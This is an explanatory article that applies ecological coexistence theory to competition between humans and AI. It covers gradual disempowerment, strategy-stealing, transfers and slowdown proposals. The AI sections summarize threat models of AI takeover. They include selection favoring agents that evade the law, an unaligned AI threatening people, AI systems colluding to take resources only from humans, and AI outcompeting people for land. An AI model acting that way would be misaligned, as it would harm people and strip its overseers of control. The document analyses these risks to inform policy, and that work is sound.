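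Noble and Fagan found that stabilization can solve both problems. It helps new species escape dangerously low numbers, which lengthens the average lifetime, and it holds back very common species, so few last extremely long. In the model in *Species abundances and lifetimes* (2013), stabilization raised average lifetimes by up to a hundred or a thousand times, depending on the speciation rate and the strength of competition between species. The environmental fluctuations described earlier also remedy the excessive ages.

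Census data point to the same weakness over decades. On Barro Colorado, Kalyuzhny and colleagues counted an average of 2,459 new trees and 2,439 deaths every five years among trees more than 10 centimetres thick. The plot holds about 21,500 such trees, so each is replaced after about 44 years on average. At this pace, drift would typically change a species with 1,000 trees by about 30 trees, or 3 percent, in 20 years, and a species with 100 trees by about 10 percent. The actual changes were too large for drift alone to explain, so Kalyuzhny and colleagues added fitness that changes randomly over time to the model.

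The way these changes vary with population size suggests a cause. If births and deaths are independent, fluctuations grow with the square root of population size, so a species a hundred times as common should fluctuate only ten times as much. If good and bad years affect a whole species together, it should fluctuate a hundred times as much. *Neutral dynamics with environmental noise* found fluctuations proportional to population size in three sets of field data.

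#### The estimate of 3,500 years

Azaele and colleagues used the same forest to estimate how long its abundance pattern would take to recover from a disturbance. In their model, a species with x individuals changes on average at the rate

b − x/τ

per year, plus random fluctuations whose size grows with the square root of x. The constant b stands for immigration, new species or an advantage when rare, and τ is the recovery time. A species displaced from its usual number bτ loses a fraction 1/τ of the displacement each year, so 37 percent remains after τ years.

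Fitting the model to the change in each species' population between the 1990 and 1995 censuses gave a τ of 3,500 ± 1,000 years for trees thicker than 10 centimetres, and 2,900 ± 1,100 years for all stems thicker than one centimetre. With a τ of 3,500 years, half of a disturbance would disappear in about 2,400 years.

The uncertainty is wide because only about 0.14 percent of a disturbance should disappear between two censuses five years apart. Nobody has observed the forest recovering, and the figure assumes that the conditions of the early 1990s continue for thousands of years. The estimate is also weak evidence on whether births and deaths alone cause the forest's changes. Once the abundances are known, choosing τ fixes the strength of the random fluctuations in the model, so the fitted τ may partly reflect fluctuations caused by the weather.

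The neutral model's predictions for how long species persist in one place also matched the shape of the data for North American breeding birds, Kansas grasslands, a New Jersey forest and fish in an estuary. These fits do not solve the problem of species ages, because local persistence depends heavily on immigration, and a species can return to a site without having any advantage there or having been an equal competitor.

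#### Fossil pollen and repeated censuses

Fossil pollen records cover a longer period than any census. In 2003 James Clark and Jason McLachlan used them to track tree abundances in Ontario since the last ice age. If forests at different lakes drift separately, they should grow steadily more different. Instead, the variation between sites soon levelled off, which Clark and McLachlan took as evidence of strong stabilization. Volkov, Hubbell and colleagues replied that immigration in a neutral model can also keep forests from drifting apart. The pollen data are therefore stronger evidence against drift without immigration than against Hubbell's full theory.

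Later tests used more of the available data. O'Dwyer and Cornell (2018), in *Cross-scale neutral ecology and the maintenance of biodiversity*, derived how neutral abundances should change with the size of the area. This allows a stricter test, in which one model must fit both local and regional data. For tropical forest, the parameter values that fitted the regional data were incompatible with those that fitted the local data.

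Takeuchi, Ohtsuki and Innan (2022), in *Non‐zero‐sum neutrality test for the tropical rain forest community*, counted the species that appeared between censuses at Barro Colorado and at Pasoh in Malaysia. Their simulations let the total number of trees vary, so the test did not depend on Hubbell's assumption that it stays constant. The test rejected neutrality in both forests when the interval between censuses was long enough.

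Allowing slight departures from equality is enough to correct some of neutral theory's failed predictions. In plots along the Manu River in Peru, the seven most common tree species were more abundant than the theory predicted. Noble and Fagan note that Hubbell could fit these data by allowing small differences in survival. But small differences like these can also greatly shorten coexistence, as the simulations of nearly neutral communities showed.

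### Drift in small communities

Drift is too slow to explain the abundance of common trees, but it should have a strong effect in small communities. Gilbert, Levine and Hille Ris Lambers (2012), in *Quantifying ecological drift in annual plant communities*, tested this with 135 plots of six annual grassland species. All plots began with the same density of viable seed from each species but differed in total size. In the first two years, variation in the species' shares was from 3 to more than 20 times as large among small communities as among large ones.

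At first, most of the variation came from which seeds happened to germinate. In the second year, differences in how many seeds individual plants produced also mattered. In Levine and HilleRisLambers's earlier simulation, based on measured plants, seed output varied so much among plants of the same species that drift would act roughly as if there were only a fifth as many flowering plants.

Gilbert and Levine (2017), in *Ecological drift and the distribution of species diversity*, reported results for communities spanning a 40-fold range of sizes over three generations. Small communities lost many species and quickly diverged. Drift was stronger than neutral models predicted, even though species' populations grew faster when rare.

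Drift was strong mainly because a large fitness gap made competition unequal. If 600 plants are divided equally among six species, each species has 100 plants, and chance typically changes its numbers by about 10 percent in a generation. If one species instead has 500 plants and the other five have 20 each, chance typically changes the numbers of each rarer species by about 22 percent. Competition makes most species scarce, and chance then removes some of them. Strong drift is therefore not evidence that competitors are nearly equal.

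Competition had more control over the outcome in larger communities. Jewell and Bell (2022), in *A basic community dynamics experiment*, grew four species of duckweed and related floating plants in 48 outdoor tanks for 12 weeks, about a dozen generations. Each tank started with roughly 2,000 to 3,000 plants, in one of four mixtures that gave each species between 10 and 40 percent of the total weight. Tanks with the same starting mixture should have diverged if drift dominated, whereas tanks with different mixtures should have become more alike if competition did.

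The tanks mostly became more alike. *Lemna minor* came to dominate most of them whatever its starting share, while two other species became rare. Jewell and Bell estimated that the community was moving toward an equilibrium of about 70 percent *L. minor*, 25 percent *Spirodela polyrhiza*, 4 percent *L. trisulca* and 1 percent *Wolffia columbiana*. They concluded that each species' share increased when it was below equilibrium and decreased when it was above.

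The evidence that competition outweighed drift is stronger than the evidence that all four species would persist. Even without stabilization, a stronger species' share grows more slowly as it approaches 100 percent, and counting errors can make an overestimated species seem to decline by the next census. An equilibrium of 1 percent is also hard to distinguish from slow exclusion. For two of the species, most of the variation came from differences between tanks with the same starting mixture, which Jewell and Bell attributed to drift. For *Spirodela*, this partly reflects the design, because its average starting share was already 25 percent, leaving competition little to change.

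Experiments with microbes can be repeated many more times. In *Direct quantification of ecological drift at the population level*, Fodelianakis, Valenzuela-Cuevas and colleagues (2020) isolated drift in simple bacterial communities and found that it made growth rates only 1.4 to 2 percent more variable on average. *Experimental systems are essential for strengthening ecological modeling of microbiomes*, a 2025 review, notes that drift mattered more in this group's work when selection was strong and dispersal was low. This agrees with the plant plots, where competition increased the effect of chance.

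In the largest recent experiment, *Stochastic Forces in Microbial Community Assembly*, Hayashi, Sánchez‐Pinillos and Toju (2026) took bacteria from forest soil and pond water and diluted each source to four strengths. They started 96 communities from each of the eight mixtures and sampled them every two days for eight days, which gave 3,072 samples. Replicates with fewer than about 10,000 founding cells often split into distinct types of community, even though their food and surroundings were the same.

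A calculation for a species that makes up 0.1 percent of the source shows why the number of founders matters.

| Founding cells | Expected cells of the species | Typical variation between replicates | Chance that the species is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |

The communities split into distinct types, whereas neutral drift among equal species would have spread them across every possible mixture. Hayashi and colleagues mainly interpret their result as chance pushing communities towards one of several stable states. The bacteria's different responses and interactions determine what those states are. They also consider that the number of founders may change which states are possible.

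As of 2026, the experimental evidence therefore supports drift much better than it supports neutrality. Chance has large effects when a community is small or newly founded, or when competition has made a species rare. Equality did not keep the species together in any of the recent experiments. The damselflies remain the best field candidate for near equality, but the experiments on them could not rule out an advantage when rare that is too small to detect but still large enough to affect coexistence.

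## Narrowing the gap between humans and AI systems

Some writers on AI treat people and AI systems as competitors for the same work, land and energy. If they are right, keeping people closer to AI systems in ability might only delay the loss of human influence, just as a narrower fitness gap only delays exclusion. Others expect people and AI systems to coexist, for reasons that partly resemble stabilizing mechanisms in ecology.

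### The case that humans and AI compete

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the most openly Darwinian version of the argument. Natural selection applies to AI systems because they vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that hold back, and people gradually lose control. The systems that spread most may not be the ones that serve people best, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it.

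Hendrycks thought AI would become much fitter than people. Computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a system with human-level skill could do 11 days of thinking in one second. It could also copy itself immediately, while raising and educating a person takes about 20 years.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system seeks power. Firms and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60 percent of US output, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and states rely on citizens for taxes and soldiers. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, this dependence would end, and firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose ground to rivals that did not.

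People might then stay rich, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for the loss of human influence, but a weaker reason to doubt that the loss will happen, because a competitor whose advantage stays constant still wins eventually.

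The economists Korinek and Stiglitz had already asked in 2017 how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny", in which population presses against scarce resources. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, turned the idea into a model much like an ecologist's ("AIAs" are artificially intelligent agents). Humans and machines are two populations, and each changes from one period to the next according to

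L′ = G(x)L

where L is the size of the population and G is a growth factor that depends on x, the goods each member absorbs. Production requires labour and something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Whatever machines absorb is not available to humans, so the two compete unless machines add more to output than they use.

If land becomes the limiting resource, human wages fall and landowners take the gains. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a summary of the economists' work, also quotes their remedy, which is for a government to tax the landowners' gains and share them out. This does not discourage production, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it.

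### Equally capable AI on the human side

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) starts from competition but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. People with 90 percent of the world's resources and equally capable aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its users want, could then expect to keep about 90 percent of the influence, which in ecological terms is a fitness gap of zero.

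Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. For example, an unaligned AI might threaten to kill people, who could not make an equivalent threat because the AI is less fragile. In the comments on his post, the writer Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could deprive people of much of the future's value. He also worried that an AI that defers to its users would repeat their mistakes. Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI that gathers resources for its users and keeps them in control, not one that acts on their hunches about how to make money. But he agreed that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

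Mistakes of that kind are the main weakness of relying on equality. When one of two equal competitors loses share, nothing restores it, and chance limits how long the two can coexist. Strategy-stealing would therefore preserve people's starting position, even if it was bad.

### Reasons to expect coexistence

#### Trade and property

Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or make 100 chairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make ten chairs. If the person makes chairs and trades each for half a report, they get five reports for an hour's work instead of one. The AI system gains too, because it gives up half a report for each chair, and making the chair on its own would mean writing one fewer report.

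This argument shows that people would have something to sell, but not that they could live on the proceeds. *four scenarios of job reducing ai* points out that people need a certain amount of food and space, and new uses for land and energy could raise the price of both faster than human productivity grows. If the land that feeds the chair-maker could instead power computers that produce six reports an hour, an income worth five reports an hour would not cover the rent.

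People might also be safe because AI systems would have reasons not to rob them. Even a system with no concern for human welfare may prefer trade if people can punish theft, or if several AI systems compete for what people produce and people can move to whichever treats them best. AI systems that own property would also benefit from the rules that protect it. Societies do not confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because everyone else would fear being next. This protection seems real, but it weakens if AI systems can agree to take only from humans, or if people produce too little to be worth competing for.

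#### Separate niches

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, notes that bacteria and other single-celled organisms survived the arrival of plants and animals, and that some found new homes inside them, so new niches do not always destroy old ones. Machines do not need oxygen and organic food as people do, so AI might use the outer planets and leave the Earth to us.

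*The Limits to AIs*, an essay Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, applies Gause's *Paramecium* experiments to the same question. AI systems need electricity, so they would compete with farms for sunlit land. But a solar panel in space receives about 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best sites on Earth average about 200. Bardi therefore expects AI systems to move mostly into space. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people, and compares the boundary to a treeline, above which grass can grow without being shaded by trees.

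Bardi calls part of his essay highly speculative and concedes that AI systems could cover the cloudy regions with panels too. The more unequal two competitors are, the more separate their niches must be for both to persist. By Chesson's inequality, a species with a tenth of its competitor's fitness can persist only if niche overlap is below 0.1, and one with a hundredth only if it is below 0.01. Mostly separate niches would therefore not be enough for humans to persist if AI had a very large advantage.

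#### Governed mutualism

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models people and AI systems as partners that supply each other's needs. People provide data, maintenance, energy and legitimacy, and AI provides memory, prediction and action. The simulations track human viability, AI development, governance and conflict from 1,225 starting combinations of AI development and governance. People and AI coexisted in 52.5 percent of them, AI dominated in 40.5 percent, and 7 percent became stuck in a state with little benefit to either side.

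The starting level of AI development mattered most, and high levels led to domination. An index of coexistence reached 0.991 in the standard case but fell to 0.320 without governance. Too much governance lowered it to 0.352 because heavy restrictions suppressed useful AI development.

The percentages depend on which starting values the grid covers, so they are not probabilities, and Chakraborty describes the simulations as stress tests of a stylized model, not measurements of real societies. An accompanying mathematical proof shows that if self-limitation, governance and penalties for conflict together outweigh the mutual benefits, the system always settles at the same point. This condition resembles the ecological rule that, to coexist, species must limit themselves more than they limit each other. But coexistence in the proof means any resting point, including one at which people fare badly.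 The proof also cannot apply to the conditions in the simulations, because the outcome there depended on the starting point.

If the outcome depends on how far ahead AI is at the start, a temporary equalizing measure that narrows the gap early could have a permanent effect. In DeMalach and colleagues' plant model, the outcome depended on starting positions in the same way.

### Which measures equalize and which stabilize

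The ecological definitions suggest sorting proposals about AI by whether they help people more when people control a small share of resources. This is an inference from those definitions, not a finding of the sources above. Fitness here corresponds to how fast each side's control of resources tends to grow, which is related to capability but is not the same thing.

| Measure | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
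| Human enhancement | Raises human ability | Equalizing |
| Human–AI teams, and AI delegates that act for people | Give people some of AI's ability | Equalizing |
| Slower AI development | Slows the widening of the gap | Equalizing |
| A guaranteed share of AI profits or land rents | Pays people more, relative to what they have, as their share falls | Stabilizing |
| Land and energy reserved for people | Reduces niche overlap | Stabilizing |
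| Strikes and boycotts | Lose force as people's work and spending matter less | Destabilizing |

A simple calculation shows how much the distinction can matter. Suppose people start with 99 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows at a continuous rate of 5 percent a year while AI-controlled wealth grows at 25 percent. One possible measure halves the 20-point gap between these rates. Another leaves the rates alone but transfers 2 percent of AI-controlled wealth to people each year. The transfer adds little to people's wealth while they own nearly everything, but it adds 18 percent a year once their share falls to a tenth.

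| Measure | Human share after 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0 |
| Gap halved | 40% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Annual transfer of 2% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 67% | 22% | 20% |

The human share stops falling when it equals the transfer rate divided by the gap, here 2/20, or 10%. Halving the gap alone looks much better than the transfer alone for 50 years, but much worse after 100. When the transfer is in place, halving the gap also doubles the share that people eventually keep, to 20%, just as equalizing mechanisms help species that already have some stabilization.

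#### Obstacles to a lasting guarantee

The calculation assumes that somebody enforces the transfer. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped needing their taxes. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to respond less to their citizens. A transfer that people can defend only with their economic power fails when they lose that power and most need the money.

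Another difficulty is that a rule that stabilizes the human share within a country puts that country at a disadvantage against rivals, unless they adopt it too. The Scientific American piece describes two AI-run states, one devoted to its people's pleasure and the other to acquiring resources and technology, and predicts that the second would become more powerful. In the example above, a country that made the 2 percent transfer would, after about 35 years, have half as much AI-controlled wealth as an otherwise equal rival that did not.

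Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI influence will probably serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They think AI delegates could help people keep up, but delegates would be an equalizing mechanism. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

#### Side effects of enhancement

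If Hendrycks's comparison is roughly right, human enhancement has a millionfold difference in speed to close. That is about 20 doublings, and people who thought twice as fast would have closed only one of them. Enhancement could also create new competitors for ordinary people. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the Darden School of Business's account of Korinek's work, explains that the superintelligent entities that push ordinary people below subsistence might be machines or enhanced humans.

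Narrowing the gap may also increase the overlap in the resources that humans and AI systems need, as it did for the finch whose preferred seeds became more like its competitor's. For example, a person who keeps up with AI systems by running AI models all day needs more of the electricity and chips that those systems need.

### How long human–AI teams keep an edge

Chess offers the longest record. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year, Kasparov played the first prominent match in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person could add little or nothing to the best of them in normal play. Human-computer teams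 therefore kept their edge over programs alone for somewhere between ten and twenty years. The estimate is imprecise because few later tournaments matched strong teams against the strongest programs running alone.

Later evidence from other tasks suggests that the advantage of human-AI teams depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined results from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, although they did better when the person was the stronger one. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4 diagnosed written cases about as well as those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage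 points higher than the doctors without it.

A human-AI team can lose its advantage over the AI alone even if the person's skill never declines. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 percent of an AI's mistakes but also overrules 3 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the reviewer fixes 6 answers in 100 and makes 2.4 wrong. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer fixes 1.5 and makes 2.85 wrong. The advantage disappears when the AI's accuracy reaches about 91 percent.

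These experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so people now probably improve on AI in fewer tasks. But a reviewer who slightly lowers the average score may still be worth keeping if they can stop a system that is pursuing the wrong goal.

### How much time slower development buys

Recent estimates of what a slowdown achieves are more precise. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay at Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an explanation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US companies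 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that six weeks without pretraining at Anthropic delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues (Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

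Waiting periods do more, because they apply to every new model. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

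| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing progress in capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce them. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay progress by that long. Their figures and Lifland's come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

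The results are consistent with a simple calculation in which the fitness gap widens. If AI's advantage doubled every six months, halving it once would delay competitive exclusion by less than six months.

Others want a much longer slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour when it needs to stop.

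### Where the analogy fails

Unlike species, which do not design their competitors, people design and own AI systems and can try to shape their goals. When an aligned AI controls a great deal of wealth on someone's behalf, that wealth counts toward the person's share rather than a competitor's. Who the competitor is therefore depends on whether alignment works and on whose behalf the systems act. If alignment works only for a few owners, everyone else may face the same competition from those owners.

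Unlike other competing species, people can also pass laws that change the growth rates, the overlap or both, for example by taxing a competitor or reserving resources for themselves. This is the strongest reason to doubt that exclusion is inevitable. But people can do this only while they have enough power, and Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to shape politics. If human political influence falls along with the human share of wealth, people will find it harder to pass the laws that would help them.

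Losing share is also different from extinction. A species that loses share in a full forest loses trees, but people can lose share in a growing economy and still become richer. In the example with no protective measure, people own only 0.4 percent of all wealth after 50 years, but they have about 12 times the wealth they started with.

That reassurance does not apply to things in fixed supply. If people and AI systems spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, people with 0.4 percent of the wealth can afford 0.4 percent of the land, which is roughly the area of France if we count all of the Earth's ice-free land. People could then have plenty of manufactured goods and entertainment but not enough farmland. The ecological analogy is therefore most useful for land and energy and least useful for goods that AI makes abundant. People who already own land would gain from its rising price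 if they kept it, so Korinek and Stiglitz's proposal to share land rents is especially relevant.

### When bought time has value

Extra time has some value even if people eventually lose their influence, because they live through those years. But delaying AI would harm some of the people who are ill now if, as Amodei believes, AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

The larger benefit comes from using the time to build something lasting, such as reliable alignment or a guarantee that holds when people are weak. Suppose that researchers and governments are equally likely to finish that work at any time in the next ten years. A delay of 2 or 3 days then raises the chance of finishing in time by less than 0.1 percentage points, a delay of 126 days by about 3.5 points, and a delay of a year by 10. Doubling the speed of the work also helps. If dangerous AI is three years away,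 it raises the chance from 30 to 60 percent.

Some proposals tie the delay to a condition instead of a date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances until AI development can continue without catastrophic risks. The halt would have to withstand pressure from everyone who could gain by breaking it, so verification is central to the plan.

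The same pressure limits what one company can do. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need the option to slow down to allow time for security measures and stronger oversight, but that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown. Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement.

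Extra time is most useful while people still hold most of the wealth and political power. A country whose citizens own nearly everything can adopt a yearly 2 percent transfer from AI-controlled wealth at almost no immediate cost, because there is little such wealth to tax. Once AI systems or their owners hold nine tenths of the wealth, the same law would take 1.8 percent of all wealth every year from those best able to block it.
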